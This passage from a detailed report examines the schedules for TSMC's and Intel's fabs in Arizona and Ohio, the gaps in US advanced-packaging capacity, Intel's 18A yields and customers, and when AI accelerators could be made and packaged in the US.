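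Fab 3 seems more likely to start production in the second half of 2028 than in 2029. TSMC now has an experienced workforce in Phoenix, and N2 will by then have been in production in Taiwan for almost three years, so the process should be about as mature as N4 was when fab 1 opened. The Taiwanese investment weekly 先探投資週刊 also puts fab 3's first contribution in 2028 at the earliest. Either date would meet the official promise of production by the end of the decade. Full output would follow in 2029 or 2030 if production starts in 2028, and in 2030 or 2031 if it starts in 2029.

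### Is TSMC getting faster at building in Arizona?

The table compares the three fabs that are furthest along. The figures for fabs 2 and 3 depend on dates TSMC has yet to meet, and the installation time for fab 3 assumes that installation either takes as long as at fab 2 or follows Wei's rule.

| Interval | Fab 1 | Fab 2 | Fab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to first tools | 20 months | at least 46 months | 29 months |
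| First tools to volume production | 22–24 months | 9–11 months | 9–12 months |
| Total | 42–44 months | at least 55 months | 38–41 months |

TSMC has roughly halved the time it needs to install and qualify tools, the stage where fab 1 had problems. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because TSMC moved the first tools into fab 1 before the building was ready. That early move also helps explain why fab 1 has the shortest time from groundbreaking to first tools.

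The total time has hardly improved. At 38 to 41 months, fab 3 would take only a few months less than fab 1, and still longer than the 30 months that VerWey found for US fabs of the 2010s. Fab 2 is the slowest of the three. TSMC may still have learned from fab 1, since it chose to slow fab 2 down and then speed it up again. But the published dates don't yet show that Arizona is catching up with Taiwan.

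There are good reasons to expect some improvement at later fabs, since much of TSMC's early effort in Arizona carries over to them. In a talk in early 2025, Wei said every step there needed a permit and the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local regulations did not cover many features of such a plant, so TSMC spent $35 million on experts to help draw up about 18,000 rules. It brought in construction workers from Texas and found it cheaper to ship sulfuric acid from Taiwan than to buy it locally. Suppliers have also followed TSMC to Phoenix, including the gas company Linde and Taiwan's Sunlit Chemical.

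But permits still take time. In January 2026, Wei said that progress was very good and that the government had helped, but that TSMC still had to meet all the permit requirements.

TSMC's bigger change is building several fabs at once. It started fab 2 about 20 months after fab 1, and fab 3 more than two years after that. It had begun preparing the site for fab 4 by July 2026 and broke ground on fab 5 less than five months later. The site's capacity can grow faster even if each fab takes as long to build as before.

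### Fabs 4 and 5

In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for fab 4 and for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. By July it had started preparing the fab 4 site. In December President Trump attended the groundbreaking for fab 5, on a second piece of land TSMC had bought nearby.

Trump said fab 5 would make the world's first 1.4 nm chips, meaning A14. TSMC's announcement doesn't support this, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. The announcement lists N4, N3, N2 and A14 for the site as a whole, but gives no node or production date for fab 5.

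The timing also makes Trump's claim very unlikely. TSMC plans to start A14 at a new plant in Taichung, Taiwan, that should reach mass production in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025). To beat that date in Arizona, TSMC would have to bring fab 5 from groundbreaking to production in about two years, far faster than it has built anything there.

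If fabs 4 and 5 take 30 months (VerWey's average) to 41 months (the longer estimate for fab 3) to start production, fab 4 would open between January and December 2029, and fab 5 between June 2029 and May 2030. The fab 4 dates may be too early because they are counted from site preparation. Neither would likely reach full output before 2030, and both could still be increasing output in 2031 or 2032.

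The trade press has similar expectations. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), which draws on TrendForce, lists production targets of 2030 or earlier for fabs 3 to 6. The article may reflect older plans, since it still listed fab 2 for 2028 the day after TSMC moved it to 2027. Fab 6 would need an exceptionally quick start to be in production by 2030.

TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, and has told officials there that a property tax break would influence its decision. A fab on an undeveloped site in a new state would have little chance of reaching full output by 2030.

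### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its planned investment four times:

| Date | Total planned | What TSMC planned to build |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 3 fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 fabs, 2 packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least 4 more fabs or packaging plants |

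The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the new total at 12 fabs and packaging plants. At the December groundbreaking, Trump raised the investment figure to $365 billion, but TSMC later said it was still $265 billion.

The 12 plants will probably include fewer than the ten fabs reported by IBTimes UK, which says the other two will do packaging. On TSMC's July call, Wei announced "several" more logic fabs along with packaging plants. He put the addition at four or more plants and confirmed that this number included packaging. If TSMC builds exactly four, at least one will do packaging, so the site would have no more than nine fabs.

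Most of the $265 billion has no timetable. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The full amount is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and Wei said in January that most of its new capacity was going there. Unless TSMC's spending rises enormously, a large part of the Arizona plan will be built after 2030.

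In November 2024, when TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs, the Biden administration finalized a grant of up to $6.6 billion and access to up to $5 billion in loans. The grant equals about 10% of TSMC's planned spending at the time and 2.5% of its current planned total.

The tax credit is worth more. If the full $65 billion qualified, the credit would be about $16 billion at the original 25% rate and $23 billion at the current 35%. The real amount will be lower because some spending does not qualify. The credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on fab 5 less than four weeks before that deadline, though it attributes its expansion to customer demand.

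Production in Arizona costs about 30% more than in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*. The extra cost matters less to TSMC than it once would have, because the company's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Fab 1 already contributes to profits.

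### How many wafers?

In December 2022 TSMC said fabs 1 and 2 would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year when complete, or about 50,000 a month. It has not published a figure for each fab. The original plan for fab 1 was 20,000 wafers a month, and TechPowerUp reported that TSMC would start with 10,000 and then double output. Construction Owners estimates the current rate at 24,000 a month, at or near full capacity, but names no source.

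If fab 1 makes 20,000 to 24,000 wafers a month, fab 2 should add roughly 26,000 to 30,000. Even if all of fab 2's wafers went to AI chips, they would supply about a tenth of the 260,000 extra wafers a month that AI might need by 2030. TSMC may have enlarged fab 2 since 2022, so the share could be somewhat higher.

TSMC's long-term plan is to expand the site into an "independent GIGAFAB cluster", Wei said on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). A gigafab makes at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a copy of another news report. That is at least twice the planned output of fabs 1 and 2.

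TSMC has also said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and newer nodes will be in Arizona once the cluster is complete. It has given no date for this, though people often quote the figure as if it described the near future. In January 2026 an analyst asked when TSMC would reach 20% or 30%, and Wei talked about yields, demand and land without naming a year. Fabs 1 and 2 don't count toward the 30% because they make chips on older nodes, so Arizona will have no 2 nm capacity until fab 3 opens, probably in the second half of 2028. Taiwan will keep adding 2 nm capacity in the meantime.

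TSMC gave the 30% figure before July 2026, when it added $100 billion to the Arizona plan and said it was building 13 plants in Taiwan, so the share could now end up higher or lower.

### Who gets the chips

Apple was fab 1's first customer and appears to take most of its output. At the groundbreaking in December, Apple's Tim Cook said the plant would make more than 100 million chips for the company in 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. If each chip is the size of a typical phone processor, roughly 110 square millimeters, a wafer yields about 500 working chips. Apple's order would take about 200,000 wafers, or 70–85% of fab 1's annual output at 20,000 to 24,000 wafers a month. The share is lower if many of the chips are smaller, such as those for watches.

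AMD makes server processors at TSMC's Arizona site. According to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in spring 2025 that production of its fifth-generation EPYC processors would begin there later that year. The article calls the location "the new fab", which must have meant fab 1, because TSMC had only just broken ground on fab 3. By December 2026 AMD had shipped millions of EPYC processors made in Arizona. AI data centers use many server processors, but these are not accelerators.

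Nvidia celebrated the first wafer of its Blackwell accelerators from Arizona in October 2025. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has said how many have followed, and finished wafers still need advanced packaging, which Arizona has lacked. If Apple's share of the output is close to 70%, Nvidia can't be getting many wafers. TSMC could give AI customers more of fab 1's capacity only by taking it from Apple or AMD, and it says it does not favor any customer.

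### How far Arizona trails Taiwan

| Node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2–3 years |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | Almost 5 years |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mid-2028 to autumn 2029 (estimate) | 2½–4 years |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | No date | – |

TSMC's Arizona site is now two full nodes behind Taiwan, with N4 in production in Arizona and N2 in Taiwan. The gap will shrink to one node when fab 2 opens in 2027 and should still be one node in late 2028, with N2 in Arizona and A14 in Taiwan.

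The lag matters less for AI than for phones, because accelerators usually adopt a new node later. When fab 2 opens, N3 will be almost five years old, but AI companies will probably still want more of it than TSMC can supply. Fab 1's 4 nm process is becoming less useful for AI as Nvidia moves on from Blackwell.

TSMC starts each node in Taiwan because its development teams are there, and moving an unfinished process to Phoenix would slow them down. On the company's April 2026 call, Wei said it gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because increasing production quickly requires "tight integration with R&D operations".

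Taiwan's government also restricts the transfer of new technology. It reviews large overseas investments by chipmakers, and officials have long said that fabs abroad must stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In late 2025 officials described a stricter rule of two generations. Once A14 is in production, N2 at fab 3 would meet that rule if officials count A16 as a separate generation, but not if they group A16 with N2, as TSMC does. Grouping them could delay 2 nm production in Arizona even if fab 3 is ready in 2028. N3 at fab 2 would comply on either count once A14 is in production, but in 2027, before A14 starts, it would comply only if A16 counts separately.

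## Packaging: why wafers made in Arizona have gone to Taiwan

A wafer from TSMC's Phoenix fab carries dozens of logic dies. Before an AI die can work as an accelerator, it needs advanced packaging, which connects it to memory and lets it attach to a circuit board. TSMC does this packaging only in Taiwan, so AI wafers made in Arizona for American companies have usually been shipped there. Several companies plan to package these chips in the US. The first new plant should start production in early 2028, but the US probably won't be able to make and package accelerator logic in volume until 2029.

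### One Blackwell wafer, from Phoenix to a server

Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs uses two dies, so one wafer can supply at most about 30 GPUs. Testing comes before packaging because one bad die can ruin a whole package, including its expensive HBM.

CoWoS packaging has two stages. In the chip-on-wafer stage, machines place the working logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, a finely wired base layer that is still the size and shape of a wafer. In the on-substrate stage, they cut the interposer into units and mount each one on a substrate. TSMC does most of the chip-on-wafer work itself and passes some of the on-substrate work to other packaging companies.

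| Step | Where it happens in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | Mostly Taiwan, some in Phoenix |
| Making the HBM | Mostly South Korea |
| Chip-on-wafer stage | Taiwan |
| On-substrate stage and final testing | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and the US |

Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026) reported that many of the chips Apple and Nvidia buy from the Phoenix fab still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The packaged GPUs may well return to the US to be built into servers. In April 2025 Nvidia said that Foxconn would build AI servers for it in Houston and Wistron in the Dallas area.

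### TSMC's own plant

TSMC added two packaging plants to its Arizona plans in March 2025, but was still applying for a permit for the first one in January 2026. TrendForce (2025) cited a Taiwanese press report that the fabs were advancing too quickly for TSMC to delay packaging until it had a new site outside the existing campus.

In April 2026 TSMC executives said construction had begun. Kevin Zhang, a deputy co-chief operations officer, told Reuters that TSMC would have CoWoS and 3D-IC (die-stacking) "capability there before 2029, so that's still our goal". The target is therefore the end of 2028, but having the capability is a weaker promise than volume production. Some headlines gave the opening date as 2029.

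The plan looked less settled after the October earnings call than it had in April. NOWnews reported that Wei said TSMC was evaluating advanced packaging capacity in the US and discussing specifications with customers, which is odd for a plant already under construction. TSMC may have committed to the building without deciding exactly which packages it will make there, or Wei may have been talking about further plants. He gave no new date. In December, IBTimes UK still listed two planned packaging plants without opening dates.

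According to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*, which does not name its source, TSMC first wanted the Arizona plant to package chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. It reportedly switched to CoWoS and die stacking because Nvidia and AMD wanted so much of both.

Panels are attractive because packages are getting large. Chipmakers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages and plans to reach 14 reticles. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer could hold at most 16 five-reticle packages or five 14-reticle packages, and it holds fewer in practice because the round edge wastes space. But in July Wei said TSMC's new packaging line needed about another year to mature, so CoWoS is safer for a plant that has to open in 2028.

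TSMC's federal grant supported its three original fabs, not packaging. The investment tax credit covers packaging plants, and the first one has met the deadline for starting construction. Tariffs may be another incentive to package chips in the US. UDN says chips returning from packaging in Taiwan face a US tariff of at least 15%, though it again cites no source.

### Amkor could open first, but may not do the whole job

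Amkor, an American packaging company with most of its factories in Asia, is building a plant in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix. When it announced the project in November 2023, it planned to spend $2 billion and start production within two to three years, with Apple as the first customer. In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million, about a fifth of the planned cost.

Amkor later moved to a larger site and broke ground there in October 2025. It raised the planned investment to $7 billion over two phases, with more than 750,000 square feet of cleanroom. It now expects to finish the first building by mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028, more than a year later than it first planned. It has not said how many packages or wafers the plant will handle each month.

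It is also unclear how much of the packaging for an AI accelerator Amkor will be able to do. Amkor and TSMC agreed in 2024 to bring several of TSMC's packaging technologies to Arizona, but in April 2026 Zhang told Reuters that they were still discussing the technology and that there were "still some moving parts". UDN expects Amkor to handle InFO, the packaging Apple uses for its phone processors, and to help with the on-substrate stage of CoWoS. If that is right, Amkor could not turn a Blackwell wafer into GPUs on its own, and the dies would still have to go to Taiwan for the chip-on-wafer stage until TSMC's Arizona packaging plant opened.

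SPIL, part of the Taiwanese packaging group ASE, has also announced an Arizona plant. UDN expects it to share the on-substrate work with Amkor, but gives no opening date.

### Intel already packages chips in the US

Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024. The company's 2024 CHIPS award included up to $500 million for its New Mexico site. Outside customers can use Intel's packaging for dies that TSMC made.

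Intel's main alternative to CoWoS is EMIB. It puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate, only where two dies exchange data, instead of placing every die on one large interposer. The newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to the dies and memory above.

According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that orders for EMIB-T were growing and that the technology was meeting its yield and reliability targets. He also said Intel was preparing to increase production for customers' 2027 products. That production could give the US a packaging route a year or more before TSMC's plant opens. But in the reported remarks, Tan did not say where Intel would do the work. Intel also packages chips in Malaysia, so EMIB-T orders may not be filled in the US.

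In July TSMC's Wei welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology, because more packaging from anyone would let TSMC sell more wafers. In October he hinted that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then could not get enough supply. That help may do little in the short run, since CoWoS itself is sold out and a product designed for EMIB-T would need a new package design. He also said he doubted that any other company could produce five-reticle packages as TSMC does, a claim that serves TSMC's interests.

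| Plant | Status | Production | Federal grant | Published monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, New Mexico | Open since January 2024 | EMIB-T for customers' 2027 products, location unconfirmed | Up to $500 million for the site in the 2024 award | None |
| Amkor, Peoria | Under construction since October 2025 | Early 2028 | Up to $407 million | None |
| TSMC, Phoenix, first plant | Under construction since April 2026 or earlier | Before 2029 (goal) | None specifically for packaging | None |
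| TSMC, Phoenix, second plant | Planned | No date | None specifically for packaging | None |
| SPIL, Arizona | Announced | No date | None found | None |

### How much packaging would Arizona need?

Without capacity figures for the plants, the best approach is to estimate how much packaging the fabs would need. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that the four largest accelerator designers used about 580,000 CoWoS wafers to package the dies from 400,000 logic wafers. That is roughly 1.5 packaging wafers per logic wafer, though the ratio will change as package designs do.

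TSMC's first two Arizona fabs should eventually make about 50,000 wafers a month. If all of those were used for accelerators, packaging them would take around 75,000 packaging wafers a month, which is about TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. If a third were, it would take about 25,000. TSMC added roughly that much capacity in Taiwan during 2024 alone, so a plant of that size is feasible, but it would be a large first project in a new country.

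Most of fab 1's current output does not need CoWoS. Apple's phone processors use InFO, and AMD's server processors use a simpler package. The shortage of local CoWoS will matter much more if AI companies get a large share of fab 2, which should start making 3 nm wafers more than a year before TSMC's packaging plant is ready.

That gap comes largely from a late start. Amkor expects to go from groundbreaking to production in 27 to 29 months. TSMC's packaging plant would take about 32 months if construction began in April 2026 and production starts at the end of 2028. Both times are shorter than the 38 to 41 months estimated for TSMC's third Arizona fab. If TSMC had started building the packaging plant when it announced the plan in March 2025, the plant could have opened within months of fab 2.

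### Does a fab without packaging nearby add anything?

In normal times, wafers made in Arizona add to the world's supply of accelerators even if they have to go to Taiwan for packaging, although critics of the project sometimes argue that such wafers do nothing for the US. Wafers are easy to ship. A bare 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 24,000 of them, a high estimate of fab 1's monthly output, weigh about three tons without their boxes. Air freight adds days to a process that already takes around 16 weeks from finished logic die to shipped accelerator.

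Extra wafers can be useless when packaging is the tighter limit, as Wei suggested it was in July. This is a better version of the argument, but it applies equally to wafers made in Taiwan, because world supply depends on the total amount of packaging, wherever it is.

TSMC is adding a lot of packaging capacity in Taiwan. Two packaging plants are in mass production at Chiayi, in the south, and TSMC plans three more on a site of roughly 90 hectares, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that archaeological finds had delayed one of the first two buildings, which would not reach mass production until 2027. If these are the same buildings, TSMC has beaten that schedule. The Chiayi plants can package wafers made in Arizona as easily as wafers made in Taiwan.

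Testing is another part of the back-end problem. Wei also said in July that some products needed more of it and that testers were in short supply. A new packaging plant in either country will not help much if it can't get testers.

The critics are mostly right about a Taiwan crisis. If a blockade or war cut off the island before the new US packaging plants opened, the Phoenix fabs might keep making wafers for a while, but customers would lose access to the CoWoS lines that the chips were designed for. Intel's US plant and Amkor's existing plants in South Korea could take some of the work. Customers would first have to adapt and qualify their packages, which would take months at least, and neither company could replace TSMC's volume.

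Even then, companies could store finished dies and package them later, so a short crisis would only delay the accelerators. A long one would leave the US with a growing stock of unpackaged logic dies and very few new AI chips.

Local packaging would therefore be much more valuable in a crisis than in normal times. At full output, the first two Arizona fabs would make about 600,000 wafers a year, more than the four big accelerator designers used in 2025. In an emergency, the US could in principle direct most of those wafers to AI, but to use them it would need enough packaging capacity, as well as substrates, which come mainly from Japan and Taiwan.

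### When the US could do both

The earliest plausible plan for US packaging with TSMC's technology is for early 2028, and it depends on Amkor being able to do both stages of CoWoS. If Amkor does only the on-substrate stage, the US will have to wait for TSMC's plant at the end of 2028. Intel could provide an earlier route if it packages Arizona-made dies in New Mexico for a 2027 product, but no company has announced such a plan.

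A new packaging line also needs time to increase its output, so the best estimate for when companies could both make and package accelerator logic in volume in the US is 2029. The HBM in those accelerators would still come largely from South Korea.

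## Intel in Arizona and Ohio

Intel started volume production of 18A, its rival to TSMC's 2 nm node, in Arizona in late 2025, almost three years before TSMC is likely to make 2 nm chips in Phoenix. But Intel uses nearly all of its wafers for its own processors, and none of its 18A products so far is an AI accelerator. It could make accelerators for outside customers, though probably not before 2029. Intel has delayed its Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 or 2031.

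| Fab | Groundbreaking | Original production date | Latest date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Fab 52 | September 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 (met) | In volume production on 18A |
| Arizona, Fab 62 | September 2021 | 2024 | By the end of 2028 | Tools going in |
| Ohio, first fab | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030–2031 | Frame going up |
| Ohio, second fab | September 2022 | 2025 | 2032 | Under construction |

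### Fab 52 and its yields

Intel built Fabs 52 and 62 side by side at its campus in Chandler, near Phoenix. It originally planned them for two processes, 20A and 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel cancelled 20A in 2024, and Fab 52 now makes chips using 18A.

Intel's Fab 52 took about 50 months from groundbreaking to volume production, compared with 42–44 months for TSMC's first Phoenix fab. TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, while Intel was still developing 18A, which combines a new type of transistor with power delivery through the back of the wafer. Intel uses 18A to make the Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake laptop processors and Clearwater Forest, a server processor with up to 288 cores.

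Lip-Bu Tan said yields were "horrible" when he became Intel's chief executive in March 2025. A year later Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, said some wafers still yielded far more than others. Intel did not expect yields to reach industry standards until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). In November 2026 Tan put the yield at 70%, but he did not say whether he meant dies that pass basic tests or dies good enough to sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.

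A process that yields 70% on a laptop chip would yield much less on an accelerator, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. The simplest model is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area)

The part of Panther Lake that Intel makes on 18A measures about 1.15 square centimeters. If Tan's 70% yield refers to that die, the process leaves about 0.31 defects per square centimeter. The table applies this rate and two lower ones to a die of 8 square centimeters, about the size of the dies in Nvidia's largest GPUs.

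| Defects per square centimeter | Yield, Panther Lake die | Yield, large accelerator die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 70% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 45% |

The lower rates are the normal range for a mature process. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) reports that BlueFin Research Partners, an investment research firm, believed Intel had reached that range by July 2026. That estimate fits Tan's later figure only if Tan was counting dies good enough to sell, or had a larger die in mind.

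The model makes large dies look worse than they are. Designers add spare circuits, sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off, and can split an accelerator into smaller dies. Still, Intel has yet to sell a large accelerator die made on 18A, so outsiders can't check how well one would do.

### How much Intel keeps for itself

BlueFin estimated that in July 2026 Intel was making about 30,000 wafers a month on its 18A process at Fab 52 and a fab in Oregon combined. That is more than the 20,000 to 24,000 leading-edge wafers a month that TSMC's first Phoenix fab makes.

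Intel's manufacturing division, Intel Foundry, charges the company's product divisions for wafers, so its accounts show how much work it does for others. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers paid $293 million of its $5.8 billion revenue, or 5%, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Some of this probably came from packaging and from Altera, a chip company that Intel controlled until September 2025, so the share of 18A wafers that went to outsiders was probably even smaller. In the third quarter the division's revenue rose to $6.7 billion, but Intel (2026) subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions, which suggests that outsiders still accounted for very little.

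Intel does not have spare wafers to offer outside customers. BlueFin thought 18A output was enough for Intel's own needs, but three weeks later Intel said demand was outpacing supply. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026) reported that Intel could meet only half the demand for its chips, including those on older nodes. An outside customer would compete with Intel's own server processors for capacity. The slump in PC sales, which Intel expects to last at least through the first half of 2027, may free some 18A wafers, but Intel can use them for its Clearwater Forest server processors.

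Intel can add capacity most quickly inside Fab 52, where Hardwareluxx saw large areas still empty in 2025. Fab 62 will take longer. Intel announced in October 2026 that it was installing tools there and expected operations to begin by the end of 2028, about 26 months later. TSMC plans to take 9 to 11 months between first tools and volume production at its second Phoenix fab. Intel has not explained the difference, but it was still doing construction work when the tools arrived and may not have ordered all of them.

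Intel has not said which node Fab 62 will use or how many wafers it will make. TechSpot expects it to use 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. If the fab starts volume production at the end of 2028 and takes the usual one to two years to ramp up, it will reach full output between late 2029 and late 2030.

### Ohio: from 2025 to 2031

In January 2022 Intel announced two fabs in New Albany, near Columbus, and said the site could eventually hold eight. The date for the first fab has since moved twice:

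| Date of statement | First Ohio fab |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Operating in 2025 |
| 2024 | Complete in 2027 or 2028 |
| February 2025 | Complete in 2030, operating in 2030 or 2031 |
| August 2026 | Complete by 2031 |

Intel cited financial reasons for the second delay. Its manufacturing chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, told employees that construction would continue "at a slower pace", though Intel could speed up if customers wanted the capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*). Tan slowed the work further later in 2025 because he thought Intel had built too much too soon.

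Intel's statements in 2026 neither changed the 2030–2031 date nor made it more certain. In August the company was still on track to complete the first fab by 2031, but its deadlines depended on customer demand, according to WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). "By 2031" may be a looser way of stating the 2030 completion date. In October Intel announced that workers had installed the first large roof truss, but gave no new schedule. The dates in press reports that month all came from February 2025.

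Most of the work on Intel's Ohio fabs remains to be done. Intel had spent a little over $5 billion there by the end of 2025, about 18% of the $28 billion it plans to spend on the first two fabs. Workers had put in 6.4 million hours by February 2025, while Exyte estimates that one large fab takes 30 to 40 million.

Work has sped up again in 2026. Hardwareluxx thinks production could realistically begin in late 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, slightly ahead of Intel's own date. On that schedule, the fab would not reach full output until sometime between late 2030 and 2032, or until 2032 or 2033 if it opens in 2031.

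### The grant that became a shareholding

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.86 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon (Intel, 2024), about $600 million less than its preliminary offer. Intel also planned to claim the investment tax credit on more than $100 billion of spending. At the original 25% rate, the credit could be worth over three times as much as the grant.

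The department was supposed to pay the grant in installments as Intel reached construction and production milestones. It had paid $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the Trump administration decided to use the rest to buy Intel shares instead. The government agreed to invest $8.9 billion, made up of the $5.7 billion left from the grant and $3.2 billion promised under Secure Enclave, a program for military chips. In return it got nearly 10% of Intel, at $20.47 a share (Arizona Technology Council, *Intel third quarter 2025 results*, 2025).

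The deal weakened the government's control over the construction schedule. Intel received the $5.7 billion at once, and the amended agreement dropped the earlier project milestones, so the Commerce Department can no longer withhold installments if the Ohio fab is delayed. The Biden administration had wanted subsidized projects to start production by 2030, according to the construction magazine ENR. The Ohio fab could miss that date even if Intel keeps to its current plan.

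As a shareholder, the government now gains if Intel wins customers. It can also buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its manufacturing business, which makes selling the fabs less attractive.

Intel is building slowly in Ohio because it has chosen to spend first on capacity it can use sooner. Lack of money no longer explains the pace. Intel raised $23 billion by selling shares in 2026, more than twice what the government put in. In July it increased its planned capital spending for the year to over $20 billion and said 2027 spending would be significantly higher, with most of it going to US sites.

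### Why the next fab depends on customers

A contract chipmaker orders most of the tools for a chip before it starts making that chip. Tools are the largest part of a fab's cost, and they lose value while they sit idle. TSMC can order them early because it has hundreds of customers, and if one cancels, another will usually take the capacity. If one of Intel's customers cancels, Intel has mainly its own products to fill the capacity.

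Chip designers want to see good yields and enough capacity before they commit a product to Intel, but Intel wants commitments before it pays for the capacity. Tan's predecessor, Pat Gelsinger, built first and hoped that customers would follow, whereas Tan wants customers to commit first. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might drop 14A, the node after 18A, if it couldn't find a significant outside customer.

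Demand for Intel's own server processors has since led the company to relax that condition. In the second quarter of 2026, before any large outside customer had signed, Intel committed to high-volume production of 14A in 2028. It plans risk production for its own products in the second half of 2027. The node no longer depends entirely on outside customers, but the amount of capacity Intel builds for it still depends on them. TechSpot expects Intel to start 14A in Oregon and use Ohio as the second site, so a large outside order could bring the Ohio date forward.

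### Who has signed up?

On November 18, 2026, Tan said Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief later said the customer would use 18A-P, which entered risk production in June. Neither named the customer or disclosed the size of the order. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) reports that Tan spoke at a conference and that Intel did not confirm the deal in a press release or regulatory filing.

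| Company | What is known | Wafer order for an accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed customer | Signed for 18A-P, November 2026 | Unknown |
| Socionext, a Japanese chip designer | Plans to develop chips on 18A-P, August 2026 | None announced |
| Microsoft | Signed for Intel packaging and Xeon server processors, November 2026 | No; Intel has not confirmed a 2025 report about the Maia 2 accelerator |
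| Apple | Reported talks since May 2026, possibly for Mac chips | No |
| Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project | Intel joined as manufacturing partner | None announced |
| SK Hynix, a memory maker | Rumored lease of part of the Ohio site | No |

Calling the new customer Intel's first outside 18A customer is generous. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, pointed to the earlier Socionext deal, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differs. Microsoft had also committed in 2024 to using 18A for data center chips. Microsoft's November 2026 agreement with Intel covers packaging, and Intel did not say which chips it would package or who would make their wafers.

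No accelerator designer has publicly confirmed a volume wafer order with Intel in 2026. The unnamed customer could be one, but Apple, Nvidia and several cloud companies are plausible guesses. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in 2025, but it had sold a quarter of its stake by the end of September 2026, according to ABC Money.

### Moving an accelerator from TSMC to Intel

Even if a customer signed a firm order with Intel today, the accelerators would take years to arrive. TSMC and Intel each give designers a process design kit, a set of files that describe the transistors and the rules for laying out circuits. Intel cannot manufacture a layout made with TSMC's kit.

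A designer moving a chip to Intel can keep its architecture and much of the code that describes its logic. Engineers must rebuild the physical design with Intel's standard circuit blocks, and buy or develop new versions of the interfaces to HBM and to other chips. On 18A they must also route power through the back of the wafer, which changes the wiring and how the chip sheds heat. They check the riskiest parts on small test chips before committing to the full design. The first wafers of the full design then take months to make, and the designer usually has to fix errors and make another version.

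The table assumes that a designer starts in December 2026. The first two durations are rough estimates for a large chip, and the third comes from Epoch AI.

| Step | Duration | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| New physical design and test chips | 12–18 months | December 2027 to June 2028 |
| First wafers, fixes and qualification | 9–15 months | September 2028 to September 2029 |
| Packaging and shipment | About 16 weeks | January 2029 to January 2030 |

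The first accelerators would therefore ship in 2029 or at the very start of 2030, about when Fab 62 should be adding capacity. If Microsoft began moving Maia 2 in October 2025, when the reports appeared, the same durations would put its first shipments earlier, between late 2027 and late 2028.

The 14A process would not be quicker. Intel released a nearly final design kit for it in October 2026. TechSpot expects risk production for outside customers in 2028 and volume production in 2029, so accelerators on 14A would ship between mid-2029 and spring 2030.

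### Will the shortage bring customers?

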